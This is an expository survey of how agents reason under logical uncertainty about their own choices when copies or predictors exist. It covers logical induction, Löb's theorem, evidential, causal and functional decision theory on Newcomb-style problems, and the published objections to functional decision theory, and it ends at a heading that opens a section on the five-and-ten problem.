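# Logical uncertainty about one's own policy in agents that are predicted or copied

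## Why an agent's own choice can be a logical fact it does not know

The code and input of a deterministic computer program determine its output, so the statement "this program returns *a* on this input" is true or false as a matter of logic. An agent that is such a program may not know which while it is still running. Logical uncertainty about one's own policy, the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions, is the state of not having worked out what that rule yields. Decision theory, which studies how an agent ought to choose among actions, doesn't fit such an agent well, because it usually assumes that the agent could have taken a different option and compares what would have happened in each case. This uncertainty matters most when something else in the world, a copy of the agent or a predictor, works out the same answer.

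The standard illustration uses calculators instead of agents. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be nearly sure that the other does too, although nothing travels between them. To rule out the calculators' shared history on Earth as the explanation, the paper also considers a pair on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens have discovered the axioms of arithmetic independently. The displays still agree, although the two machines have only the sum in common.

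Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, a different value of that function would have changed both outputs. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who writes down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidental match does not count. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink if the Paris one had been green. The relation also holds between imperfect machines. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in one circuit, so one display is excellent but not conclusive evidence about the other.

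The program could also be an agent's decision procedure. A copy is then a second device that runs the same program. A predictor is a process that works out what the agent will do, perhaps from a few notes or by simulating it in full. If the agent is deterministic and the predictor's model of it is exact, the prediction matches the action for the same reason that the two displays match, even if the predictor finished yesterday.

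If a deterministic agent's program returns *a* on a given input, it does so by logical necessity. There is no possible world in which it returns *b* on that input, just as there is none in which 6288 and 1048 have a different sum. Yet to choose well, the agent has to ask what would happen if it did *b*. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and a deterministic agent faces one for every option it turns down.

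### Agents outside and inside their world

Most formal models of choice avoid the difficulty by keeping the agent out of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only through the screen and controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the input with the best output. He can hold in his head the whole game and every other game he might be playing. He may not know which one he is playing, but he always knows how each would respond to any given button presses. His brain is not part of the game, and he never has to think about it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. Their formal example is AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment and is itself uncomputable.

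Emmy, a robot, is inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed inputs into. She has a world with herself in it, and which action she takes is one more fact about that world. Since she will only ever take one, it is unclear what she is comparing when she judges it better than the rest. Emmy is an embedded agent, and Demski and Garrabrant give such agents four features:

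- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

These features are connected. Because Emmy is smaller than her world, the world has room for another robot with the same code and experiences, or for a machine that models her. Once it contains either, her output channel is hard to locate, because a variable labelled "Emmy's action" could stand for what one robot does or for what both do. Her size also means she cannot hold a complete model of the world that includes herself, so she cannot work out every consequence of what she knows, whereas Alexei is stipulated to have no such gaps.

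### What ordinary probability does with a known program

Ordinary probability theory does not let an agent that knows its own program be uncertain about what it will do. One of the theory's laws is that if A implies B, then $\Pr(A) \leq \Pr(B)$. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a reasoner who obeys the law must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument makes its negation certain. The assumption that a reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical truth is called logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem with it by 1950.

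Put the agent's program in place of the digit. An agent that knows its source code and its present input must, if logically omniscient, give probability 1 to the action it will in fact take and 0 to all the others. When it then tries to work out how things would go given an action *A* that it will not take, the definition of conditional probability yields, for any outcome *B*,

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \wedge A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

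The agent gets no estimate for the alternative, so it has nothing to compare its action with.

A physical agent can't be certain of its hardware, so arguably it should never give an action a probability of exactly 0. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this helps much. They imagine an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left-hand path. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, and many other things would go wrong as well. The agent can now condition on "I go right", but the expected outcome is very bad, so it goes left. This is a poor reason to go left, because the estimate reflects the effects of circuit failure rather than where the right-hand path leads.

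Dropping the assumption of logical omniscience does not remove the problem either, because an agent with modest computing power may still find out what it is about to do. But it does allow the agent to be uncertain, and the agent then needs an account of sensible probabilities for sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

### Logical uncertainty

Garrabrant and colleagues picture a computer with a known program, an input wire and an output wire. Someone may be unsure of the output because a coin toss they did not see determined the input. They can't learn how the coin fell by thinking, so they have to look. Or they may know everything about the set-up but not have worked out what the program outputs, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. They can then find the answer by calculation alone. This second kind is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty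 about statements that logic or computation settles but that the reasoner has not yet worked out.

In seminar slides on the same work, Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the contrast with example probabilities. After a minute's thought, a reasoner might assign a 10 per cent probability both to an unseen random digit being a 7 and to the tenth digit of √10 being a 7. After a day, the probability for the random digit is still 10 per cent, but the probability for the digit of √10 has fallen to 1 per cent. With unlimited time, it falls to 0. An agent's uncertainty about its own deterministic choice is of the same kind as the uncertainty about √10, except that the agent resolves it by making the choice.

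The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability does not help here. It says that a reasoner who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker can set one up merely by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner does not. By that standard, only the logically omniscient are rational. To avoid this, they restrict the bookmaker to betting strategies that a computer can produce in a reasonable time.

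### Logical induction

The resulting theory treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi) = 0.5$ means the reasoner will buy or sell such shares at 50 cents on day *n*. A slow theorem-prover, called the deductive process, runs alongside this market and outputs a growing list of sentences $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq \dots$. In the main example of Garrabrant and colleagues, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner's task is to set good prices for sentences before the prover reaches them.

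Traders try to profit from the market's mistakes. Each day, a trader places orders based on the prices so far, and an efficient trader must compute its strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Until the prover publishes the sentence, the trader has a limited sum at risk. After that, every share pays out a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

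The general definition follows this pattern. On each day, take every assignment of true and false to sentences that propositional logic cannot yet rule out given $D_n$, and value the trader's holdings under each assignment. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a floor but no ceiling. The logical induction criterion is then a single condition:

> A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process.

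Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market of this kind exists for every deductive process. The delicate part of the proof concerns self-reference, which any agent that reasons about itself will meet. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should then buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at any other price. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. The theory therefore requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm merges the traders into one "supertrader", adds more of them each day, and searches for prices at which the supertrader could gain almost nothing.

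This condition implies that the price of each sentence converges, because if a price kept swinging, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a very slow program that only ever returns 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The inductor learns to assign high probability, by day *n*, to the output on input *n* being one of these values, long before anyone could finish running the program on that input. If no efficient method can distinguish the truth values of a sequence of sentences from random ones, the inductor's probabilities settle on the frequency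 of true sentences, which is about 10 per cent for "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" when *n* is large.

A reasoner like this can assign a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to its own program returning *a*, and it can do the same for other programs. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of an agent that needs some degree of confidence about whether its opponent will cooperate while it is still looking for a proof.

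The guarantees hold only in the limit, or after a finite time that has no computable bound. A trader who profits from mistakes on finitely many days makes only a finite profit, so the criterion allows any mistakes on early days. It guarantees nothing about a decision that an agent faces once, on one particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the running time is "abysmal" and that the algorithm cannot concentrate its computation on the sentence a decision depends on.

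The more serious gap for a theory of choice concerns conditional probabilities. Once the prover has ruled out that the agent's program returns *b*, the probability assigned to "it returns *b*" goes to 0, and no theorem guarantees that probabilities conditional on that sentence are reasonable. They may well be reasonable before that. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Since the proof of 1994, any conclusion follows logically from the theorem's falsity. Garrabrant and colleagues see intuitive grounds for hoping that inductors behave like the 1993 mathematician, but have no proof. Logical induction therefore gives an agent reasonable uncertainty about its own choice, but does not settle what the agent should expect from actions it will not take.

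### Löb's theorem

Some of the agents in this literature work with proofs instead of prices, and a result that Martin Löb published in 1955 governs much of what they do. Because one can encode a proof as a number, Peano arithmetic (PA) can express the claim "φ has a proof in PA". Write that sentence as $\square\varphi$, and write $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$ for the observation, made from outside the system, that such a proof exists. Löb's theorem is that for every sentence φ,

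$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA} \vdash (\square\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } \mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi.$$

If PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA proves φ. Demski and Garrabrant use the version of this result that PA can state about its own proofs, $\square(\square\varphi \rightarrow \varphi) \rightarrow \square\varphi$.

The theorem is surprising because its condition seems so weak. Anyone who accepts the axioms of PA will think that whatever PA proves is true, and so will accept $\square\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for any φ, even one that is undecided or false. Yet PA can prove $\square\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ only when it can also prove φ. Levine points out that when φ is a contradiction, $\square\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ amounts to "PA is consistent". The theorem then implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that if PA proves its own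 consistency, it proves a contradiction.

Löb's theorem can settle what a program that acts on proofs will do. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs of PA and returns *a* as soon as it finds a proof that it returns *a*. This program does return *a*, although it would seem equally consistent for it to search forever. PA can express how the program works, so it proves "if there is a proof that this program returns *a*, then it returns *a*". This is the condition of Löb's theorem, with "this program returns *a*" in place of φ. The theorem then implies that PA proves the program returns *a*, so the program finds a proof and returns *a*. The argument does not depend on whether *a* is a good thing to do.

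### Two ways of asking "what if I did *a*?"

The main decision theories agree that an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. They disagree about the hypothetical situation in which to calculate it. Let *V* be utility, *x* what the agent has observed, and *a* a possible action. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends

$$\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \text{Obs} = x,\ \text{Act} = a\right),$$

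the action that it would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends

$$\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \operatorname{do}(\text{Act} = a),\ \text{Obs} = x\right).$$

The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets the action to *a*, recalculates everything causally downstream of the action, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

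The two formulas can give different results when an agent faces a copy of herself. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1,000,000 dollars, and if both defect, each gets 1,000. If only one defects, she gets 1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Assume the twins are certain to choose alike. Under EDT, the agent conditions on her own act, which tells her what her twin does, so cooperating is worth 1,000,000 and defecting 1,000. Under CDT, her act does not cause her twin's, so the probability *p* that her twin cooperates is the same whatever she does. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000 × *p* and defecting is worth 1,000 more for every value of *p*, so she defects. Her twin reasons in the same way, and each gets 1,000.

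Certainty about one's own action also affects the two theories differently. EDT conditions on the action, so the 0/0 problem applies to it directly. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the convention that EDT ignores actions of probability 0. They note, as Wolfgang Spohn had in 1977, that a suitably extreme prior can then make an EDT agent do anything, regardless of what she knows about the world. CDT uses an intervention, which involves no such division, so it can evaluate an action that the agent is sure she will not take. But it evaluates a situation in which her output changes and her twin's does not, as if one of two calculators showed a new answer to 6288 + 1048 while the other still showed 7336. Causal decision theorists accept this because the agent cannot causally affect her twin's choice and gains by defecting whatever that choice is. Yudkowsky and Soares do not accept it, and their functional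 decision theory intervenes on the output of the decision function, so that every device computing that function changes with it. To apply the theory, an agent needs to know what else would be different if a fixed function had another value. They describe working that out from observation and experiment as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

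## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's program

The standard test for these theories is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent arrived, a predictor predicted this choice and put the million in box B if and only if it predicted one-boxing. The contents of the boxes can no longer change.

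Most discussions don't specify how the predictor makes its prediction. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program, and the predictor has a copy of it and enough computing power to run the copy to the end before the agent starts. The agent knows all this, but she doesn't know what her own program will return. Barring errors, that output also determines what is in box B.

Let *p* be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT she conditions on her own act, so the two options are worth

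$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p, \qquad \mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{two boxes}) = 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p).$$

These are equal when 2,000,000 × *p* = 1,001,000, which gives *p* = 0.5005. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, so one-boxing is worth 990,000 dollars and two-boxing 11,000.

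Under CDT, the agent's act cannot affect what is already in box B. If *q* is her probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × *q* dollars. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever *q* is, because she gets the extra 1,000 whether box B is full or empty (the dominance argument). But the predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so a CDT agent usually finds box B empty and leaves with 1,000 dollars.

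Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can do so. A predictor could enrich only people who always pick the alphabetically first option, and that would not make theirs a good rule. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that dominance is a neutral standard. Two-boxing does better if one varies the act while holding the prediction fixed, but one-boxing does better if one holds fixed the match between prediction and act. The dominance argument therefore assumes CDT's way of constructing hypotheticals, which is the point in dispute.

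### A copy in place of the predictor

The twin prisoner's dilemma from the previous section has the same structure, as David Lewis showed in 1979. Cooperating corresponds to leaving the 1,000 dollars behind, and the twin's cooperation corresponds to a full box. Even the agent's payoffs are the same:

| | Box B full / twin cooperates | Box B empty / twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **One-box / cooperate** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
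| **Two-box / defect** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The only difference is that the second run of the program now belongs to another player instead of to a predictor.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use this version to show where they think CDT goes wrong. A programmer who can alter one agent's code after the copying but before the game should make that agent defect, because the other will not change. But a programmer who is writing the code that both agents will run should make it cooperate. CDT has the agent choose as if she were the first programmer, although her position is like the second's.

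The copy need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the opponent matches the agent's act 90 per cent of the time, cooperating is followed by an average payoff of 1.8 and defecting by 1.2. In their example, an artificial agent faces such a dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it with 90 per cent accuracy.

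### Functional decision theory step by step

FDT makes room for the second run by adding a variable to the agent's model of the world. In Newcomb's problem, the procedure is as follows:

1. Besides physical facts such as the agent's act and the contents of box B, the model includes a variable for the output of her own decision function on her present input.
2. Arrows run from this variable to her act and to the prediction. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of box B, and her payoff depends on the act and the box.
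3. For each available action *a*, she sets the variable to *a*, recalculates everything downstream of it, leaves the rest alone, and works out the expected utility.
4. She takes the action with the highest result.

Yudkowsky and Soares write this as

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \operatorname{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a\right)\right),$$

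where *P* is the agent's probability distribution, *G* the graph of arrows and *x* her observations. The underlined expression is the name of a variable inside the model, and the expression on the left is the action the agent actually takes. The model thus contains a variable for the output of an algorithm run on that same model. This is harmless, because an agent can have a name for a value without knowing the value, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's from 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

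When the agent sets the variable to "one-box", her act changes to one-boxing and the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99. When she sets it to "two-box", that probability becomes 0.01. The expected values are 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, so she one-boxes. CDT performs the same kind of surgery on the act instead, which has no arrow to the prediction.

An agent who follows this argument will become nearly certain that she is going to one-box, and so 99 per cent sure that box B is full. She still does not take both boxes, because her calculation does not use the probability she gives to her own output. To evaluate two-boxing, she supposes that her function returned "two-box", and under that supposition box B is probably empty.

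FDT and EDT calculate the same two sums in Newcomb's problem. They differ when a correlation does not come from someone predicting the agent's choice. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not depend on what her function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this example "badly confused". If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion.

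A blackmail problem avoids this difficulty. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars in only two cases: the house is sound and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house is infested and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying implies that there are no termites and refusing implies that there are, so an EDT agent pays. Under FDT, her output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so she refuses.

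### Seeing the box before choosing

In both of these problems CDT gives the same advice as FDT. In the transparent Newcomb problem, due to Gary Drescher, FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT. The agent can also see into box B, which the predictor fills if and only if it predicts that she would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. If she sees the million, a CDT agent compares 1,001,000 for taking both boxes with 1,000,000 for taking only box B, and takes both. An EDT agent conditions on the full box as well as on her act, gets the same two numbers, and also takes both. The predictor foresees this, so neither kind of agent is likely to see a full box.

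An FDT agent uses her observation only to identify which variable to set, here the output of her function on the input "box B is full". She does not condition on the observation. Let *r* be the probability that she would take both boxes if she found box B empty. If the function returns "one-box" on seeing a full box, the predictor gets this right 99 per cent of the time and she receives 1,000,000 dollars. In the remaining 1 per cent, the box is empty and she gets 1,000 × *r* on average. Her expected payoff is 990,000 + 10 × *r*. If the function returns "two-box", she finds a full box only when the predictor errs, and her expected payoff is 10,010 + 990 × *r*. The best response to an empty box is to take both, so *r* is 1 and the expected payoffs are 990,010 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. She therefore takes only box B when she sees that it is full, and leaves the 1,000 dollars.

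This looks odd, but many people have different intuitions about Parfit's hitchhiker, which has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city, but only if she agrees to pay 1,000 dollars on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing 1,000,000 dollars. Once in the city, she has nothing to gain by paying, so a CDT agent refuses. An EDT agent also refuses, since her survival is no longer in question and paying would only be evidence that she is 1,000 dollars poorer. If they know this about themselves, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. An FDT agent pays, because an output of "pay" means an expected loss of 10,990 dollars (990 in payments and 10,000 from the chance of being left anyway), compared with 990,000 dollars for "refuse".

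Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT and EDT agents would both precommit to one-boxing in the transparent problem if they could. An EDT agent would also pay for a blindfold, because seeing the full box leads her to take both. FDT agents need neither precommitment nor a blindfold, since they already act as they would have precommitted to act. This depends on judging an action by probabilities from before the observation, which is called updateless choice. A later section applies it to a coin toss whose outcome is a mathematical fact.

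### Where the graph comes from

All these results use a graph that someone drew in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities in a scenario where that sentence is true. It could give, for example, the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define such an operator, so they make the graph an input to the theory.

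They also consider having the agent ask "What if I used a different decision function?" so that she doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. She could have used another function *f*, but the predictor ran *d*, the function she actually uses. For the prediction to change, she has to imagine that *d* behaved like *f*, which is again impossible.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, based on his referee's report on the paper, doubts that such suppositions make sense. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He adds that the agent presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing that her function has a value which those axioms refute.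 Her probabilities then no longer respect logical consequence, so they are not probabilities in the classical sense. It is also unclear what else should change under the supposition, such as FDT's outputs in other problems. If those outputs change too, an agent could choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, and an FDT agent needs only a narrow class of such judgements, about how predictions of her action would differ. The mathematicians' practice shows that people have usable heuristics, at least while the truth is unknown, but it does not provide a rule for an agent who can calculate her own output.

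The agent also cannot read the graph off a physical description of the world. Soares and Fallenstein make this point about CDT, which requires the agent's action to be a single node. An accurate description of a computer contains transistors but nothing labeled "the action", and if the agent runs on several machines, it may be hard to say where the action begins and ends. Representing the action as a single node also loses information. If some choices take more computation than others and the agent might overheat, its model has to include the parts that heat up. FDT has the same problem and a further one, because its graph must show every place in the world where something computes the same function as the agent. Drawing the arrow to the prediction requires already knowing that the predictor runs the agent's program, and FDT includes no method for discovering this.

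### The agent may be the simulation

An alternative answer needs no impossible suppositions. If the predictor runs the agent's program on the same input, the program runs twice, and the agent cannot tell from her experience which run she is. In the predictor's run, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suggested this answer by 2013, and the statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes it part of a general defence of CDT. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which an accurate simulation of someone's thoughts is itself a conscious being.

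Let *s* be the agent's probability that she is the simulation, and suppose that she wants the real participant to be rich, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the real participant to gain $1,000,000. If she is the real participant, it causes her to lose $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when 1,000,000 × *s* is more than 1,000 × (1 − *s*), or when *s* is above about 0.001. With one simulation and one real run, *s* is presumably about a half, so CDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. Neal adds that if the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, the agent may do best by choosing at random.

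The supposition about her wants is necessary because a selfish agent could reason differently, as a reader points out in the discussion beneath William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). If she is the simulation, she will stop existing once she has chosen, so her choice makes no difference to her. She should therefore act as if she were real, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes.

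A predictor that reads the program's source code and proves that it returns "one-box", without running it, causes more trouble for this answer. There is no second run that the agent could be, so her choice causes nothing in the past under any hypothesis about where she is. CDT then recommends two-boxing again, though the prediction is just as accurate. One could reply, as another commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests, that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent is also conscious, but this is hard to believe of a short proof. Anyone who understands why FDT agents one-box can predict that a given FDT agent will do so without simulating her thoughts. In FDT the predictor's method makes no difference here, provided the graph has an arrow from the agent's function to the conclusion of the proof. Neal holds that only simulation could make predictions nearly perfect, but his standard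 problem involves human beings, whose source code nobody can read.

Most of Neal's paper concerns predictors who rely on statistical patterns in facts about a participant, such as age and school grades, rather than on simulation or proof. Neal argues that such predictors could exist with present technology, and that they need only be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, which at these payoffs means just over 50.05 per cent. He thinks it is clearly rational to take both boxes against them, though he advises taking one box if the predictor simulates the agent. On a natural reading, FDT agrees with him in both cases, because a statistician who knows the agent's age is not computing her decision function.

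### Objections to functional decision theory

MacAskill counts that last result against FDT. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor can do better than chance by asking where people come from. He argues that most ways of predicting people are more like this than like running their program, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replies in a comment on the essay that two-boxing may well be right against such weak methods. He also thinks a suitable account of logical hypotheticals could make part of the agent's reference class change along with her, though usually not by enough to alter the prediction.

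Both MacAskill and Schwarz think that FDT gives absurd advice to agents who already know what situation they are in. In MacAskill's example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs 100 dollars to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that she was predicted to take Right. She is the last person in the universe, so no one will predict her again. FDT recommends Left, because if her decision function returned "Left" there would almost certainly be no bomb. FDT therefore violates a principle MacAskill proposes, that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should take the option with the best outcome.

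A reader noted that MacAskill does not specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If she did not, then seeing one shows that the predictor has made an error, and an agent who chooses by her earlier probabilities can take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the prediction concerned this exact situation, with the bomb in view. Demski accepts that FDT then recommends Left, and he defends that recommendation. By the probabilities that define the problem, an agent disposed to take Left saves 100 dollars and runs a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning. That is a good bet unless avoiding the fire is worth more than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars to her. He compares her to a gambler who complains about the odds after losing. The disagreement is therefore over whether an agent who knows that she has lost should still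 choose by the odds she began with.

In one of Schwarz's examples, an agent can pay a blackmailer one dollar to avoid ruin. FDT recommends refusing, since people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that the agent is already being blackmailed, and that not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. In another of his cases, an agent is deciding whether to have a child, which would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having a child, she would probably not exist. She would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having the child. One reader objected that the case leads to an infinite regress if every generation is certain to choose alike. Schwarz replied that he had assumed only a probable match, and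 that in this version he sees no sense in which FDT agents do better than CDT agents.

The deepest objection concerns the phrase "computing the same function". MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the minus sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes, and no further fact determines which interpretation is right. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether the predictor ran the agent's function, or about what FDT recommends.

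The calculator example alone does not establish this much, because the sum determines both displays on either reading. A graph with an arrow from the sum to each display gives the same hypotheticals whether or not one arrow includes a change of sign. FDT only needs the prediction to depend on the agent's function, and it still does if the predictor writes "no" for "yes". MacAskill has a stronger version of the objection. On most accounts of physical computation, a process computes a function if some mapping takes its physical states to the computation's states. With enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost any complicated process computes almost anything. Some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and FDT would then have her imagine a different economy for each option. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude this, and that none yet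 exists. He replies that anyone who thinks suffering depends on what a brain computes needs such an account too. He also suggests that the arrows might express an agent's subjective judgement, as probabilities do for a Bayesian. FDT could then give definite advice to an agent who already has a graph, but two agents with different graphs could receive different advice, and no fact would settle which advice was right.

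MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendations jump implausibly. In a series of cases where a mere physical cause, like the lesion, gradually becomes more like a predictor, a tiny change must at some point switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. Demski answers that small changes can switch CDT's recommendation in the same way, for instance when they tip an uncertain agent from favoring one causal structure to favoring another. This seems right, since any rule that picks the best of several options will switch at the point where two of them are equally good.

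### What it means for a theory to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by claiming that FDT agents end up with more utility. Schwarz points out that this depends on the comparison. If an FDT agent and a CDT agent have both received a blackmail letter, or both see a full box B, the CDT agent does better. FDT does better only if one also counts how often each agent gets into those situations. MacAskill would separate the question of which act is right from the question of what sort of person it is best to be. A causal decision theorist can say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, and also that it is beneficial to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance if others can tell what sort of person one is.

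Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the comparison precise with structural equations, the standard tool of causal statistics. His model of Newcomb's problem has a variable *D* for the decision theory that an agent follows, with arrows to her act and to the prediction. There is no arrow from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes first. He measures a theory by the average payoff if a policy-maker could make the whole population follow it. With accurate beliefs and a sufficiently accurate predictor, CDT leads everyone to two-box and EDT leads everyone to one-box. Let Δ be the amount by which switching the population from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. At the usual payoffs,

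$$\text{CDT does better than EDT if and only if } \Delta < \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001.$$

CDT wins if the predictor cannot detect a change of decision theory (Δ = 0), and EDT wins if the theory completely determines the prediction (Δ = 1). The threshold of 0.001 also explains the break-even point of 0.5005. If the predictor would be right with probability *p* under either theory, Δ is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which equals 0.001 exactly when *p* is 0.5005. On this measure, EDT's calculation gives the right answer if the predictor's accuracy would survive a change of theory, but may not if the accuracy comes from facts about the agent that the change would not affect. Sjölander assumes that theories that recommend the same act lead to the same predictions, so FDT would score the same as EDT here.

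People could have followed a different decision theory, so this comparison needs no counterpossibles. It suits a policy-maker or programmer who can act before the predictor does. An agent already in front of the boxes can no longer choose her program. If she holds *D* fixed in Sjölander's model and changes only her act, the prediction doesn't change. This is the hypothetical CDT uses when it recommends taking both boxes.

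## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that can prove what it will do

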